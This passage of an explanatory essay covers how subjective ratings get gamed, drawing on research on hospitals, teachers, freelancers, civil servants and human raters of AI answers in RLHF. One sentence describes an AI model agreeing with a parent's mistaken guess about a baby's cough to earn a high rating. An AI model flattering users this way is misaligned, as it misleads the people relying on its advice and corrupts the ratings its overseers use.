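Bentham's kind of secrecy avoids many of these objections. An organisation can publish every criterion, explain why each one matters, and wait until the work is done to reveal which parts it will assess. It can also hide who the rater will be, which makes it harder to court one person. If it records how it chose what to assess, outsiders can check afterwards that nobody rigged the choice. But a hospital that loses funding because the draw picked its weakest department can reasonably complain that another hospital, just as weak elsewhere, was luckier. In Ederer and colleagues' model, higher pay can make up for that bad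 luck, but a public hospital's patients would get no such compensation.

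## Winning over the rater instead of improving the work

Influence activity is the effort people spend on pleasing or persuading the rater. An organisation that hides who the rater will be is trying to discourage it. In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, Milgrom (1988) traced influence activity to the fact that, in ordinary jobs, contracts usually don't compensate workers for what managers decide later and changing jobs is costly. If a manager can choose whom to promote or transfer, employees will waste time trying to influence the choice.

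Winning over the rater is less useful when the score is a fixed count. A windscreen fitter can raise a count of windscreens installed by rushing the work, but not by charming the foreman. A subjective rating is the foreman's opinion, so anything that sways the foreman, including charm, can change the rating.

Winning over a rater produces an error specific to that rater, unlike errors that raters share, such as a tendency to be swayed by references. A fitter who courts the foreman gets a higher score from the foreman, but other raters won't make the same mistake unless the fitter courts them too. An organisation can therefore reduce the error by averaging several raters' scores, or detect it by comparing the scores of a rater the worker had reason to court with those of a rater the worker had no reason to court.

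Milgrom's remedy was to limit managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to employees but little to the organisation. Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, added that an organisation can restrict access to decision-makers, change its criteria to favour people who do productive work, or pay people to spend their effort well. They concluded that an efficient organisation would use payment only as a last resort. But restricting access has a drawback, because employees often know things the manager needs to hear.

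### Yes-men

Employees with access may not tell the manager what they know. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that the incentives meant to make employees work can also give them a reason to repeat their supervisor's opinion. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* outlines the model. A manager needs to estimate a number. A worker can investigate it and get a more accurate estimate by working harder. The manager also has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the manager can't pay the worker for being right, and has to pay for being close to the manager's own estimate.

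This works only if the worker has no hint of the manager's view. The worker then does best by investigating carefully and reporting the result, because both are estimating the same thing and a more accurate finding will tend to be closer to the manager's estimate.

For example, suppose the manager of the health service wants to know what percentage of parents misread an answer. The manager's guess has a mean squared error of 4, compared with 1 for an editor's investigation. The editor finds that 14% misread it, but hears from a colleague that the manager expects about 10%. If the rumour and the editor's finding predict the manager's estimate equally well, the editor's best strategy is to report 12%.

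| What the editor knows about the manager's view | What the editor reports | Mean squared error of the manager's final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% | 0.8 |
| A rumour that it is about 10% | 12% | 2.4 |
| It is exactly 10% | 10% | 4 |

In the last row, the manager learns nothing from the investigation. In the middle row, the manager may know that the editor shades reports but can't undo the shading without knowing which rumour the editor heard, because a report of 12% could also come from an editor who found 12% and heard 12%.

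The rumour also gives the editor less reason to work. Suppose the mean squared error is 6 for a lazy investigation and 1 for a careful one. Working hard then cuts the expected squared gap between the report and the manager's estimate from 10 to 5 without the rumour, but only from 3.3 to 2.5 with it.

Prendergast found that a firm may do better without incentive pay, because workers then stay honest, although they have less reason to investigate. The wish to conform is also likely to lead to more centralised decisions. That could make matters worse if, as Milgrom and Roberts argue in a passage quoted on adambrown.info, any centralisation of authority leads to costly influence activities. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel (1993) expected firms to respond to supervisors' favouritism by linking pay less closely to performance and allocating rewards through bureaucratic rules.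 A firm could check supervisors' decisions directly, but that has problems too, including more yes-men.

Removing an adviser's bonus doesn't always make the advice honest. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an adviser and a manager prefer the same project, but the adviser values the option of choosing no project less than the manager does. The adviser may then recommend a project that looks good over one that would be better for both, because the manager might reject the better one.

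### The experiment with Chinese civil servants

Influence activities are hard to study because people hide them, and because a worker who helps the boss may simply be helpful. De Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem with an experiment in two Chinese provinces, reported in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*. A national programme there hires graduates as clerks, teachers and nurses in rural townships on two-year contracts. Most of the graduates want a permanent post afterwards, and about 40% get one. Each has two supervisors, a Communist Party leader and an administrative leader, who both assign work. Normally one of them evaluates the graduate, and the graduate knows which one. Graduates can try to win over that supervisor by doing his tasks first, making his tea or collecting his children from school.

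For each of 3,785 graduates in 788 townships, De Janvry and colleagues randomly chose one of the graduate's two supervisors as the evaluator. They told two-thirds of the graduates at the start who the evaluator was. The rest knew only that each supervisor had a 50% chance of being chosen. The researchers didn't tell any of the supervisors who had been chosen. Hiding the evaluator from a graduate halves the expected return on an hour spent pleasing one supervisor, but doesn't change the return on work that both supervisors value.

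About nine months later, the researchers asked both supervisors to rate each graduate from 1 to 7. When graduates had known which supervisor was the evaluator, that supervisor rated them more highly than the other did. The paper estimates this premium at 0.311 points, or 0.24 standard deviations. But that estimate measures how much the gap between the two supervisors' ratings changes when the evaluator role switches from one to the other, which counts the premium twice, so the evaluator's rating was about 0.16 points higher on average. When graduates hadn't known who the evaluator was, the same estimate was −0.097, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

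The supervisors' behaviour doesn't seem to explain the premium. About two-thirds of the supervisors in the first group didn't know whether they were the evaluator until they had finished their ratings, and the premium was almost the same whether they knew or not. Evaluators also rated graduates from their home county 0.189 points higher, but only in the group where graduates knew who was evaluating them. Evaluators could have favoured graduates from their home county in either group, so the extra points probably came from what the graduates did.

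Keeping the evaluator secret also seems to have improved the graduates' work.

| Outcome | Effect of keeping the evaluator secret |
|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating (1–7) | +0.217 |
| Rating by the supervisor who was not the evaluator (1–7) | +0.215 |
| Rating by the evaluator (1–7) | +0.049, not statistically significant |
| Monthly pay | +49 yuan (about 2.3%) |

Colleagues' ratings rose by about as much as the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Colleagues had no say in promotions, so graduates had little reason to win them over, but their ratings were still subjective and very generous. On average, 71% of colleagues placed a graduate in the top 10% of the organisation. The pay figures are useful because bonuses depended on things like attendance and overtime. Nurses who weren't told who their evaluator was earned about 116 yuan more a month, equivalent to nearly six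 extra night shifts. However, there were only 193 nurses, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evaluators' own ratings hardly changed. It seems that efforts to please the evaluator made up, in his view, for neglecting other work, while the other supervisor and the colleagues noticed only the neglect. A provincial official who looked only at the official ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two schemes.

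About a quarter of the graduates dropped out of the study, mostly because they or their supervisors changed jobs. They were no more likely to drop out under one scheme than the other. The main results held after correcting for the dropouts, though the pay estimates became less precise.

Following Milgrom and Roberts, de Janvry and colleagues separate productive influence, such as working harder on the evaluator's tasks, from non-productive influence, such as flattery and personal favours. They found clear signs of productive influence. Naming a supervisor as evaluator made graduates 7 percentage points more likely to say their most important task came from that supervisor. But the researchers couldn't observe flattery. Graduates who didn't know their evaluator were 3 points less likely to call relations with their supervisors the hardest part of the job, which might mean they flattered less.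 The researchers treat this as suggestive and take no strong position on how common flattery was.

### Students rating professors

When students rate a professor at the end of term, they know whether they liked the course but not yet how well it prepared them for the next one. Carrell and West could compare students' ratings with how well the course prepared them because the 10,534 randomly assigned students in their study attended the US Air Force Academy, which required later courses that built on the earlier ones. Even a student with a bad calculus professor had to take several engineering courses.

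Carrell and West's main results concern introductory calculus, where all the professors used the same syllabus and exam. The professors divided the marking by question, so none of them could raise their ratings by grading leniently. Carrell and West ranked the professors by their student ratings and by how much they raised their students' results. The ratings correlated at 0.36 with results in the calculus course and at −0.31 with results in later courses. The professor who ranked last for later results had the sixth-best student ratings.

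The negative correlation is less certain than it looks. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised results by only about 0.05 standard deviations, in either calculus or the later courses, so these effects are hard to measure. When Carrell and West ranked professors by their estimated effects on the two sets of results, the rankings had a correlation of −0.68. But their statistical model implies a correlation of only about −0.15, with a margin of error that includes zero. The comparison with ratings uses the same estimated effects, so the −0.31 may be exaggerated too. It is safer to conclude, as an earlier version of the study covering more subjects did, that student ratings are "poor predictors" of later achievement.

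Carrell and West could only speculate about the cause. All the professors saw the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have stuck closely to it while others taught the subject more broadly. Students who did badly in calculus may also have worked harder afterwards. Both explanations could be true even if no professor tried to win students over. Students may have given higher ratings to the wrong kind of teaching without any professor intending it. A professor who notices this and narrows the course to get better ratings is gaming them.

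### Employers rating freelancers

Ratings can also rise because raters don't want to hurt the people they rate. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and data entry, then rate them out of five stars. The share of completed jobs that got a perfect rating rose from 33% in 2007 to 85% in 2016.

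The work might have improved, so Filippas and colleagues compared employers' public ratings with their private feedback. The marketplace collected this feedback for ten months and promised not to show it to freelancers or other employers. Over that period, private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% gave at least four stars in public.

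Private feedback covered only a short period, but employers had written comments from the beginning. Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early comments to predict the number of stars from the text, then applied it to later ones. Average ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the model predicted a rise to only 4.25 from the comments. By this estimate, lower standards account for about 68% of the increase. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

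The exact share is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), estimated that it was at least 35–45%. If the comments have become inflated too, with "great" replacing "good", both figures are too low.

Filippas and colleagues explain the leniency with a simple model. An employer gets some satisfaction, b, from telling the truth. A bad rating lowers the freelancer's future pay by Δw, and the employer feels a fraction c of that loss, out of sympathy or because the freelancer might complain. The employer gives an honest bad rating only if b exceeds c × Δw. Under the paper's illustrative assumptions, Δw is 0.36 if every employer is honest and 0.18 if none is, because a good rating is worth less once everyone gets one.

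The model therefore explains why ratings end up too high, but not the spiral that Filippas and colleagues think drives inflation. They argue that as ratings rise, the same middling score hurts a freelancer more, which makes employers more reluctant to give it. Four stars, for example, can look respectable when the average is 3.7 but not when nearly everyone has five. The model can't capture this effect in its current form because it has only two possible ratings.

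In March 2015 the marketplace began publishing averages of the private scores, updating them only after every five new ratings so that freelancers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. The private scores started to rise immediately, though the written comments changed little. Employers had little reason to fear retaliation, so Filippas and colleagues conclude that many didn't want to damage a freelancer's prospects. The freelancers didn't have to do anything to get these higher scores, so by the functional definition the inflation is mostly rater error, unless freelancers plead for five stars.

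Filippas and colleagues also found rising scores in four other online marketplaces. But a buyer can still learn a lot from a long record of ratings, even when almost all of them are positive. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) fitted a model to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions, ratings identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. Suppose good sellers get a bad rating in 1% of sales and poor sellers in 10%. After 25 sales, 78% of the good sellers would still have a perfect record, but only 7% of the poor ones would. A buyer can't learn as much from a newcomer's first three ratings.

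### When pleasing the rater is good work

Part of a supervisor's job is to decide what matters, so a graduate who put the evaluator's tasks first may have been doing what the township most needed. In De Janvry and colleagues' model, an hour on one supervisor's tasks is worth exactly as much to the organisation as an hour on shared work, and only flattery is worthless. The total number of hours in the model is also fixed, so keeping the evaluator secret can improve performance there only by reducing flattery, which the researchers couldn't observe.

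The measured gains could also have come from longer hours, which the nurses' bonuses suggest some graduates worked. Shared work may also have been worth more than the evaluators' tasks. Or colleagues may just have seen more of it, in which case their higher ratings would overstate what the township gained. But the evaluators probably lost little, since their ratings didn't fall. De Janvry and colleagues add that secrecy might not help if the organisation can identify one supervisor as clearly the better judge and commit to using him.

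How much a yes-man increases the error also depends on who knows more. In the earlier example, the editor's investigation was much more accurate than the manager's guess, and an editor who repeated the guess raised the final error from 0.8 to 4. If the two levels of accuracy were reversed, repeating the manager's guess would raise the error only from 0.8 to 1.

Pleasing customers is closer to doing good work when they can judge what they are paying for. An employer who commissions a logo can tell whether it is the one they wanted, so a designer who works to please that employer is mostly doing the job. A parent who likes an answer about a baby's cough may still have received bad advice, and an AI model that agrees with the parent's mistaken guess (an example of sycophancy) can earn a high rating for it. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the rater would give the same score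 after seeing the outcome. A university could ask students to rate their calculus professor again a year later, after they had taken the engineering courses that depend on calculus, though by then they might have forgotten much of the teaching.

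## Evidence from hospitals, schools and offices

Few organisations check a year later whether their ratings were right. More often, a health department or school district attaches rewards and penalties to a score, sees the score rise, and has to work out how much of the rise reflects real improvement. Researchers have enough data on English hospitals and on schools in Washington, D.C., to attempt an answer. Office performance reviews are harder to study because few office jobs have an objective measure of performance, such as an exam score or a recorded time.

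### English hospital targets

From 2001 the Department of Health rated each hospital and ambulance trust in England with up to three stars. A trust is a local organisation within the National Health Service. The stars summarised performance against about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which the department called key. The government published the ratings, and managers of trusts that did badly could lose their jobs.

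Reported performance improved sharply. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but between April and June 2004 only 5.3% did. Since 1996, ambulance trusts had had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some reached only 40%. In 2002–03, when this became a key target in their star ratings, even the worst trust reached nearly 70%.

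Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected evidence on how these figures were produced. The clearest sign of gaming was in the ambulance times. Response times vary for many reasons, so a graph of them should slope down unevenly, with no jump at exactly eight minutes. In a third of ambulance trusts, the regulator found evidence that staff had "corrected" times to under eight minutes. The graph for such a trust had a spike at eight minutes, apparently from responses that had actually taken between eight and nine.

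Other distortions came to light in other ways.

| What trusts did | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Nine trusts wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records | Outsiders' pressure exposed five cases, and the trusts identified four themselves |
| Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits | Surveys by the British Medical Association |
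| Hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours | The regulator's review of ambulance trusts |
| A trust put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds | The regulator's review of that trust |
| A hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments | Clinical incident forms, which showed that 25 patients had lost their vision over two years |

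The eye hospital's figures for new patients may have been accurate. If so, an audit of its waiting list would have found nothing wrong.

Nobody audited the figures systematically, so nobody knows how common gaming was. The Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002 and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Even if it chose those trusts at random, the share of all trusts that deliberately misreported could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

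Patient surveys give a rough idea of how much of the improvement in emergency departments was real. Officially, the share of patients who spent less than four hours there rose from 77% in 2002 to 96% in 2004–05. In the surveys, it rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but if they make the same mistake every year, the change between surveys should still be about right. The surveys therefore confirm some improvement, though less than the official 19 points. Their 8-point rise may understate the real improvement, because the first survey may have taken place after part of it had already happened.

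Waits for planned hospital treatment also fell, and faster than elsewhere in the UK. At the end of March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months, compared with 10% of patients on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Those countries were also spending more on health, but they had no star ratings. *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a summary of Bevan's research by LSE, where he was a professor, concludes that the ratings "undoubtedly" reduced waits. It adds that Scotland matched England after making its health service more accountable for meeting targets.

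Deliberate misreporting at three of 41 trusts couldn't easily explain a gap that large, so much of the fall was probably real. But the comparison covers only the performance that the star ratings rewarded. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between hospitals' stars and the quality of their adult critical care. The LSE summary also gives ambulance response times as an example of a measure that is hard to manipulate, which is difficult to reconcile with the altered times in a third of trusts.

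These targets were counted rather than judged, so only some of the lessons apply to subjective ratings. An auditor can compare a reported ambulance time with the original record of the call. When a supervisor rates an employee four out of five, there is no such record, so the auditor can only ask another rater, who may share the supervisor's bias. However, a rater who sees a trolley in a hallway can refuse to count it as a bed. The neglect of follow-up appointments does carry over, because people can neglect whatever a score leaves out, whether the score is measured or judged. Where a cut-off in judged scores has important consequences, an organisation can also check for spikes there.

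### Classroom observation in Washington, D.C.

In 2009 the public schools of Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a system that scores teachers partly by watching them teach. *Does Monitoring Change Teacher Pedagogy and Student Outcomes?* (Phipps, 2024) describes the rules for its first three years. Observers gave each lesson 1 to 4 points on each of nine standards, such as asking questions that develop deeper understanding, and averaged the scores. Each teacher was observed five times a year, three times by the principal or vice-principal and twice by a "Master Educator" from outside the school. Teachers had at least a day's notice of the first visit, but the rest were generally unannounced.

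Most teachers' final scores depended mainly on these observations, but for teachers whose pupils took the relevant standardised tests, about half the score came from the pupils' results. The lowest-rated teachers lost their jobs immediately, and those one category higher lost theirs if they got the same rating the next year. The highest-rated teachers received bonuses of $5,000 to $25,000, and two top ratings in a row could bring a permanent raise of more than $20,000 a year.

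When observations are unannounced, teachers have to prepare well for every day on which an observer might come, rather than for one scheduled lesson. Phipps and Wiseman (2021), in *Enacting the Rubric*, found that D.C. teachers improved in periods when a visit was more likely, and also from one evaluation to the next. They conclude that both the pressure of a possible visit and the feedback from evaluations helped teachers improve. In Phipps's later study, raising the chance of a visit on a given day from 6% to 11% raised the average score for questioning, one of the rubric's standards, by about 0.1 points.

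Phipps also checked whether pupils benefited. The district's timetable allowed each kind of visit only in certain months. By early spring, some teachers had already had both visits due before the standardised tests, so they knew that no observer could come again until afterwards. About a quarter of the teachers had such a gap, which lasted slightly over a week on average. The timing depended mostly on observers' schedules, and Phipps found no sign that it was related to the earlier performance of teachers or pupils.

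Pupils scored about 0.01 standard deviations lower in both reading and maths for each school day on which no visit was possible, or about 0.05 lower for a week of such days. Teachers also suspended more pupils. Days without possible visits made no difference to the scores if they came after the tests, as one would expect if the visits caused the effect.

The lesson scores therefore probably overstated how people taught when no observer could walk in. But pupils also did better on a test that the observers didn't mark, so the extra effort was not just for show. The test isn't a fully independent check, though, because its results counted towards these teachers' own ratings and principals received bonuses for them. The study also covers only the weeks just before the tests, and Phipps says it is unclear how much of the effect was lasting learning.

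*Is Effective Teacher Evaluation Sustainable?* (Dee, James and Wyckoff, 2019) studied the threat of dismissal under revised rules that began in 2012–13. Final scores ran from 100 to 400. Teachers just below 250 had one year to improve, while those just above it had two. The two groups should otherwise have been very similar, so later differences between them probably came from the more urgent threat. Teachers just below the line were 11 percentage points more likely to leave. Among those who stayed, teachers who had been just below the line scored about 12 points (0.27 standard deviations) higher the next year than those who had been just above it. This second result is less certain because it loses statistical significance under several reasonable methods.

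Principals might have given threatened teachers higher scores out of kindness. If they had been raising scores to get teachers past 250, unusually many scores should have fallen just above it, but they didn't. The threat also had a similar effect on scores from principals and from Master Educators, who didn't know how the teachers had done before. These checks wouldn't detect a teacher who had learned to impress both kinds of observer without teaching any better. The clearest gains were in lesson scores and in the principal's rating of the teacher's contribution to the school, both judgements. The effect on pupils' results couldn't be estimated precisely, though Dee and colleagues cite an earlier study of IMPACT that found a positive effect. There is some reason to suspect the scores, since Hunter and Steinberg (2024), in *The Valence of Teacher Performance Feedback and Its Consequences*,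 found that evaluators probably overstate improvement among the weakest teachers.

There is better evidence that the district gained from replacing low-rated teachers. Education Next's *D.C.'s high-stakes teacher evaluations raise teacher quality, student achievement* puts the gain in reading at 0.14 standard deviations. But pupils' test results counted towards some of those ratings, so this doesn't show that the lesson scores alone identified the right teachers to replace.

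The ratings also differed by race. Blazar (2025), in *Learning from teacher evaluations that work*, reports that in IMPACT's early years the district dismissed nearly 4% of Black teachers in their first four years of teaching for getting the lowest rating, compared with 1% of white teachers. Blazar calls the difference unexpected, given research on how much Black teachers benefit their pupils. If raters' bias caused part of the difference, some teachers lost their jobs because of rating errors unrelated to gaming.

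### Whether lesson scores predict learning

Washington trained its observers carefully, and about a quarter of the teachers in Phipps's sample were rated less than effective. By contrast, Dee and colleagues cite a survey of 24 states that had reformed their evaluations, most of which still rated about 95% of teachers effective or better. A $575 million project to base personnel decisions in other American schools on measures of teaching did not meet its goals for pupils' results. Strong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Should Teacher Observation Systems be Used for Making High-Stakes Decisions?*, suspect the scores themselves may have been part of the reason.

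They collected videos of 30 maths lessons taught by trainee teachers in Texas. The teachers tested their pupils immediately before and after each lesson. Each of 18 experienced raters was then randomly assigned to one of three scoring systems. Two of these, T-TESS and TAP, are widely used in Texas, and raters using them score each aspect of a lesson on a five-point scale. Raters using the third, RATE, which Strong had helped develop, count how often the teacher does each of six things.

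| System | Correlation with pupils' gains | Agreement between raters (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| T-TESS | −0.05 | 0.54 |
| TAP | −0.04 | 0.43 |
| RATE | 0.29 | 0.47 |

T-TESS and TAP scores correlated at 0.79. Two groups of raters using different rubrics largely agreed on which lessons were good, but their scores were almost unrelated to how much the pupils learned. In the earlier model of a score, much of what they agreed on could have been b, the shared error.

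That conclusion rests on only 22 lessons with complete test results, so T-TESS's true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.38, and RATE's could be below zero. Strong and colleagues also cite a review of 20 studies in which most rubrics had small to moderate correlations, mostly positive, with pupils' results. They think RATE did better than the others but doubt that any of the three is good enough to decide who keeps a job. If jobs did depend on RATE, teachers who knew which behaviours the observers were counting could game it by repeating them.

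Observation can improve teaching even if the scores are a poor basis for dismissals. *Teacher peer observation and student test scores* (Burgess, Rawal and Taylor, 2020) reports an experiment in 82 English secondary schools in which teachers watched and scored their colleagues' lessons. Pupils' maths and English results rose by 0.07 standard deviations. The observers' own pupils also benefited, perhaps more than those of the teachers they watched, so some of the gain apparently came from watching others teach. Doubling the number of observations made no difference.

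### Calibration of staff ratings

Office managers have nothing like pupils' test results to compare with their ratings, and they have reasons to be generous, since they must explain a low rating to the employee and then keep working with them. If some managers are more lenient than others, an employee's bonus may depend on who their manager is. Companies try to correct this with calibration meetings, in which managers compare and defend their proposed ratings for similar staff and adjust some of them.

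Suppose one manager's team averages 4.4 out of 5 and another's averages 3.6. If the teams are equally good, a calibration meeting should bring both averages to about 4.0, but that would be unfair to the first team if it is better. The managers can't tell which is true from the numbers alone, so they have to discuss the work, and each of them has usually seen only one team's work closely. Calibration also can't restore distinctions that a lenient manager never recorded.

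The meeting may therefore reduce the error from lenient managers but add error from differences in how well managers argue. It also gives employees a reason to do work that makes a good story. An engineer who launches a new feature gives the manager more to say than one who prevents ten failures without anyone noticing.

Kent Beck, a software engineer, says one of the designers of Facebook's rating system told him that people doing the same job had been getting wildly different pay, and that the designers wanted fairness above all. The company wrote increasingly precise rubrics for each level of engineer. Engineers ticked off the items they had met, and managers made their own assessments, then met to calibrate the ratings against those of similar engineers. Beck calls the result "faux" objectivity and thinks that, in practice, the rating measured the manager's "storytelling" in the meeting.

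That is one person's opinion, and it doesn't show that the ratings would have been better without calibration. A company could test this by keeping the managers' original ratings and checking whether those or the calibrated ones better predict how people do under a new manager who has seen neither set. To find weaknesses in advance with less work, Beck suggests taking some recent ratings and imagining the most harmful thing each employee could do to raise their own.

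AI may change what these reviews measure, because a chatbot can turn a list of tasks into a persuasive self-assessment in seconds. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the effect on ratings depends on whom the tools help most. If they mostly help people who are bad at promoting themselves, differences in gaming ability will shrink and ratings may reflect the work better. If they mostly help people who are already good at it, those differences will grow and ratings may become less informative. These are theoretical predictions, and a company would need to compare reviews written with and without AI to find out which effect is larger.

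### Separating gaming from improvement

An organisation can estimate how much of a rise in scores is real if it also measures a result that depends on quality but doesn't count towards the score. Suppose that before a school district attaches stakes to lesson scores, pupils whose teachers score one point higher do 0.10 standard deviations better on a test. After the district attaches stakes, the average lesson score rises by half a point. If the whole rise were real, pupils' test results should improve by about 0.05 standard deviations. If they improve by only 0.02, about 40% of the rise looks real.

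Even 40% is probably too high, because noise in the lesson scores weakens their measured relationship with pupils' results. If the scores have a reliability of 0.5, a real one-point difference in teaching goes with a difference of 0.20 in results, not 0.10. If the whole gain in scores were real, pupils' results should then have improved by 0.10, so only about 20% of it looks real. The calculation also assumes that the kind of teaching the rubric rewards causes better results and isn't just more common among good teachers.

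An organisation can measure how much preparing for a visit raises people's scores by having the same raters make both announced and unannounced visits. For the visits to also keep people working hard, another one must always be possible. Washington's schools could have removed the gaps that Phipps studied by keeping a small chance of an extra visit until the tests. But unannounced visits don't help if the rater is wrong about what good work looks like.

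A comparison group without stakes shows what would have happened anyway, for example because health spending was rising. It is most useful when researchers compare something other than the score itself. The LSE summary cites research that found exam grades suffered in Wales, where the government didn't publish league tables of schools. League tables are based on those grades, so English schools might have done better by teaching more or by concentrating on pupils near the pass mark, and comparing grades can't show which. In the experiment with Chinese civil servants, de Janvry and colleagues reduced this problem by also asking the civil servants' coworkers who had no say in promotions about their work.

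An independent outcome is useful only while nobody has a reason to manipulate it. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical method that researchers later applied to records of patients' deaths would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think Shipman would probably have kept the number of deaths below the method's threshold if he had known about it. They recommend combining statistics with face-to-face inspections and random visits, partly because staff often tell inspectors things that aren't in the figures.

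## How people rate AI outputs under loose guidelines

Developers who pay people to rate AI answers usually have no independent outcome to compare the ratings with, so a lot depends on what they tell raters to look for and what raters have to do to get paid.

### What developers tell raters

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was one of the first general-purpose language models that OpenAI trained with RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes part of the instructions for InstructGPT's raters, who had to judge whether each output was helpful, truthful and harmless. The instructions gave examples of each quality. A helpful output, for instance, answers the question the user meant to ask and doesn't ramble. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness. But raters were supposed to prefer a much more helpful output if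 it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject wasn't a high-stakes one such as medicine. In borderline cases, they had to choose the output they would rather get from a customer assistant.

OpenAI used those instructions for its final evaluation, but while collecting the training data it had told raters to put helpfulness first. The two sets of ratings therefore measured different qualities, and a useful answer that contained an error could have won in training and lost in the evaluation.

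*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make these ratings as valuable as a smaller, more thoroughly checked set.

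Loose guidelines are defensible because people often recognise a helpful reply without being able to say what makes it helpful, and a written definition might leave out something that matters, as Sadler argued about essay criteria. But the researchers also told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, and the crowdworkers still often preferred replies containing broken web links, even though clicking a link would have exposed the problem.

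Later guidelines are much longer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the guidelines that the chip company Nvidia used to collect over 40,000 comparisons. Raters score each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, wordiness and overall helpfulness. They tick boxes for particular faults, write at least 50 words defending the helpfulness score, and then say which response is better and by how much. The guidelines are detailed. For example, raters must mark a response as outdated if it says that Spain has won football's European Championship three times, because Spain won again in July 2024. Raters may use a search engine to check facts but may not copy anything from a chatbot. They must also skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, which would include the parent's question about the cough.

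Most companies keep their guidelines private, though some leak. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) describes an Apple document of about 170 pages. Even long guidelines can be unclear. A review cited in *Thomson* (2026) examined guidelines that researchers had used at major language technology conferences and found that 77% had at least one of eight kinds of flaw, such as ambiguous definitions or unclear rating scales.

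### How often raters agree

Two people who choose between two answers at random will agree half the time. Real raters agree more than that, but often only slightly. The table adds three later studies to the OpenAI and Anthropic figures. *HREF* (2024) tested how well models follow instructions, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had experts compare long research reports, and *SciArena* (2025) had scientists compare AI answers to questions about the literature in their fields.

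| Who compared the answers | How often they agreed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers with its researchers | About 63% |
| OpenAI's raters with one another, in two groups | 72.6% and 77.3% |
| Graduates in the instruction-following study | About 60% to 74%, depending on the type of task |
| Experts comparing research reports | 71.4% |
| Scientists comparing answers in their own fields | 82% |

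The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of the studies allowed ties, but agreement clearly depends on the subject. The experts who compared research reports had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 on law and regulation but only 0.35 on the arts. This measure is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

Raters sometimes disagree because they weigh one quality against another differently. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave a single overall preference agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but they still disagreed about a third of the time on each. Raters can also give the same score for different reasons, as the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) did when their scores were unanimous.

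The highest published agreement figures depend heavily on how researchers handle ratings that differ from the rest. *HelpSteer2* (2024), on an earlier Nvidia dataset, reports that the kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 at first and later reached 0.706. In between, the researchers clarified the guidelines and had reviewers check every rating, but they also collected up to five ratings per answer and kept only the three that agreed most. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found a kappa of 0.389 in that dataset's individual ratings. In another dataset, MultiPref, raters disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of pairs.

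Wang and colleagues also kept the three closest ratings, and they report a kappa of 0.89. Suppose five raters score a pair −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where a negative number means the first response is better. The procedure keeps 1, 2 and 2, so the published data show a clear win for the second response. The two dissenters may have been careless, or they may have been the only ones who checked the facts. Either way, the 0.89 doesn't indicate how often two raters would agree on a new pair.

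### Shortcuts when raters can't check

Raters have to score answers even when they can't tell whether the answers are correct. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* relied on surface features such as length and the number of references, and tended to merge several criteria into one or two overall impressions.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early experiment on confidence by telling language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Raters did not see these instructions. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers' overall quality, and another marked specific faults, including factual errors. The researchers then carefully marked a sample themselves, because telling a model to sound confident might also change how often it is wrong.

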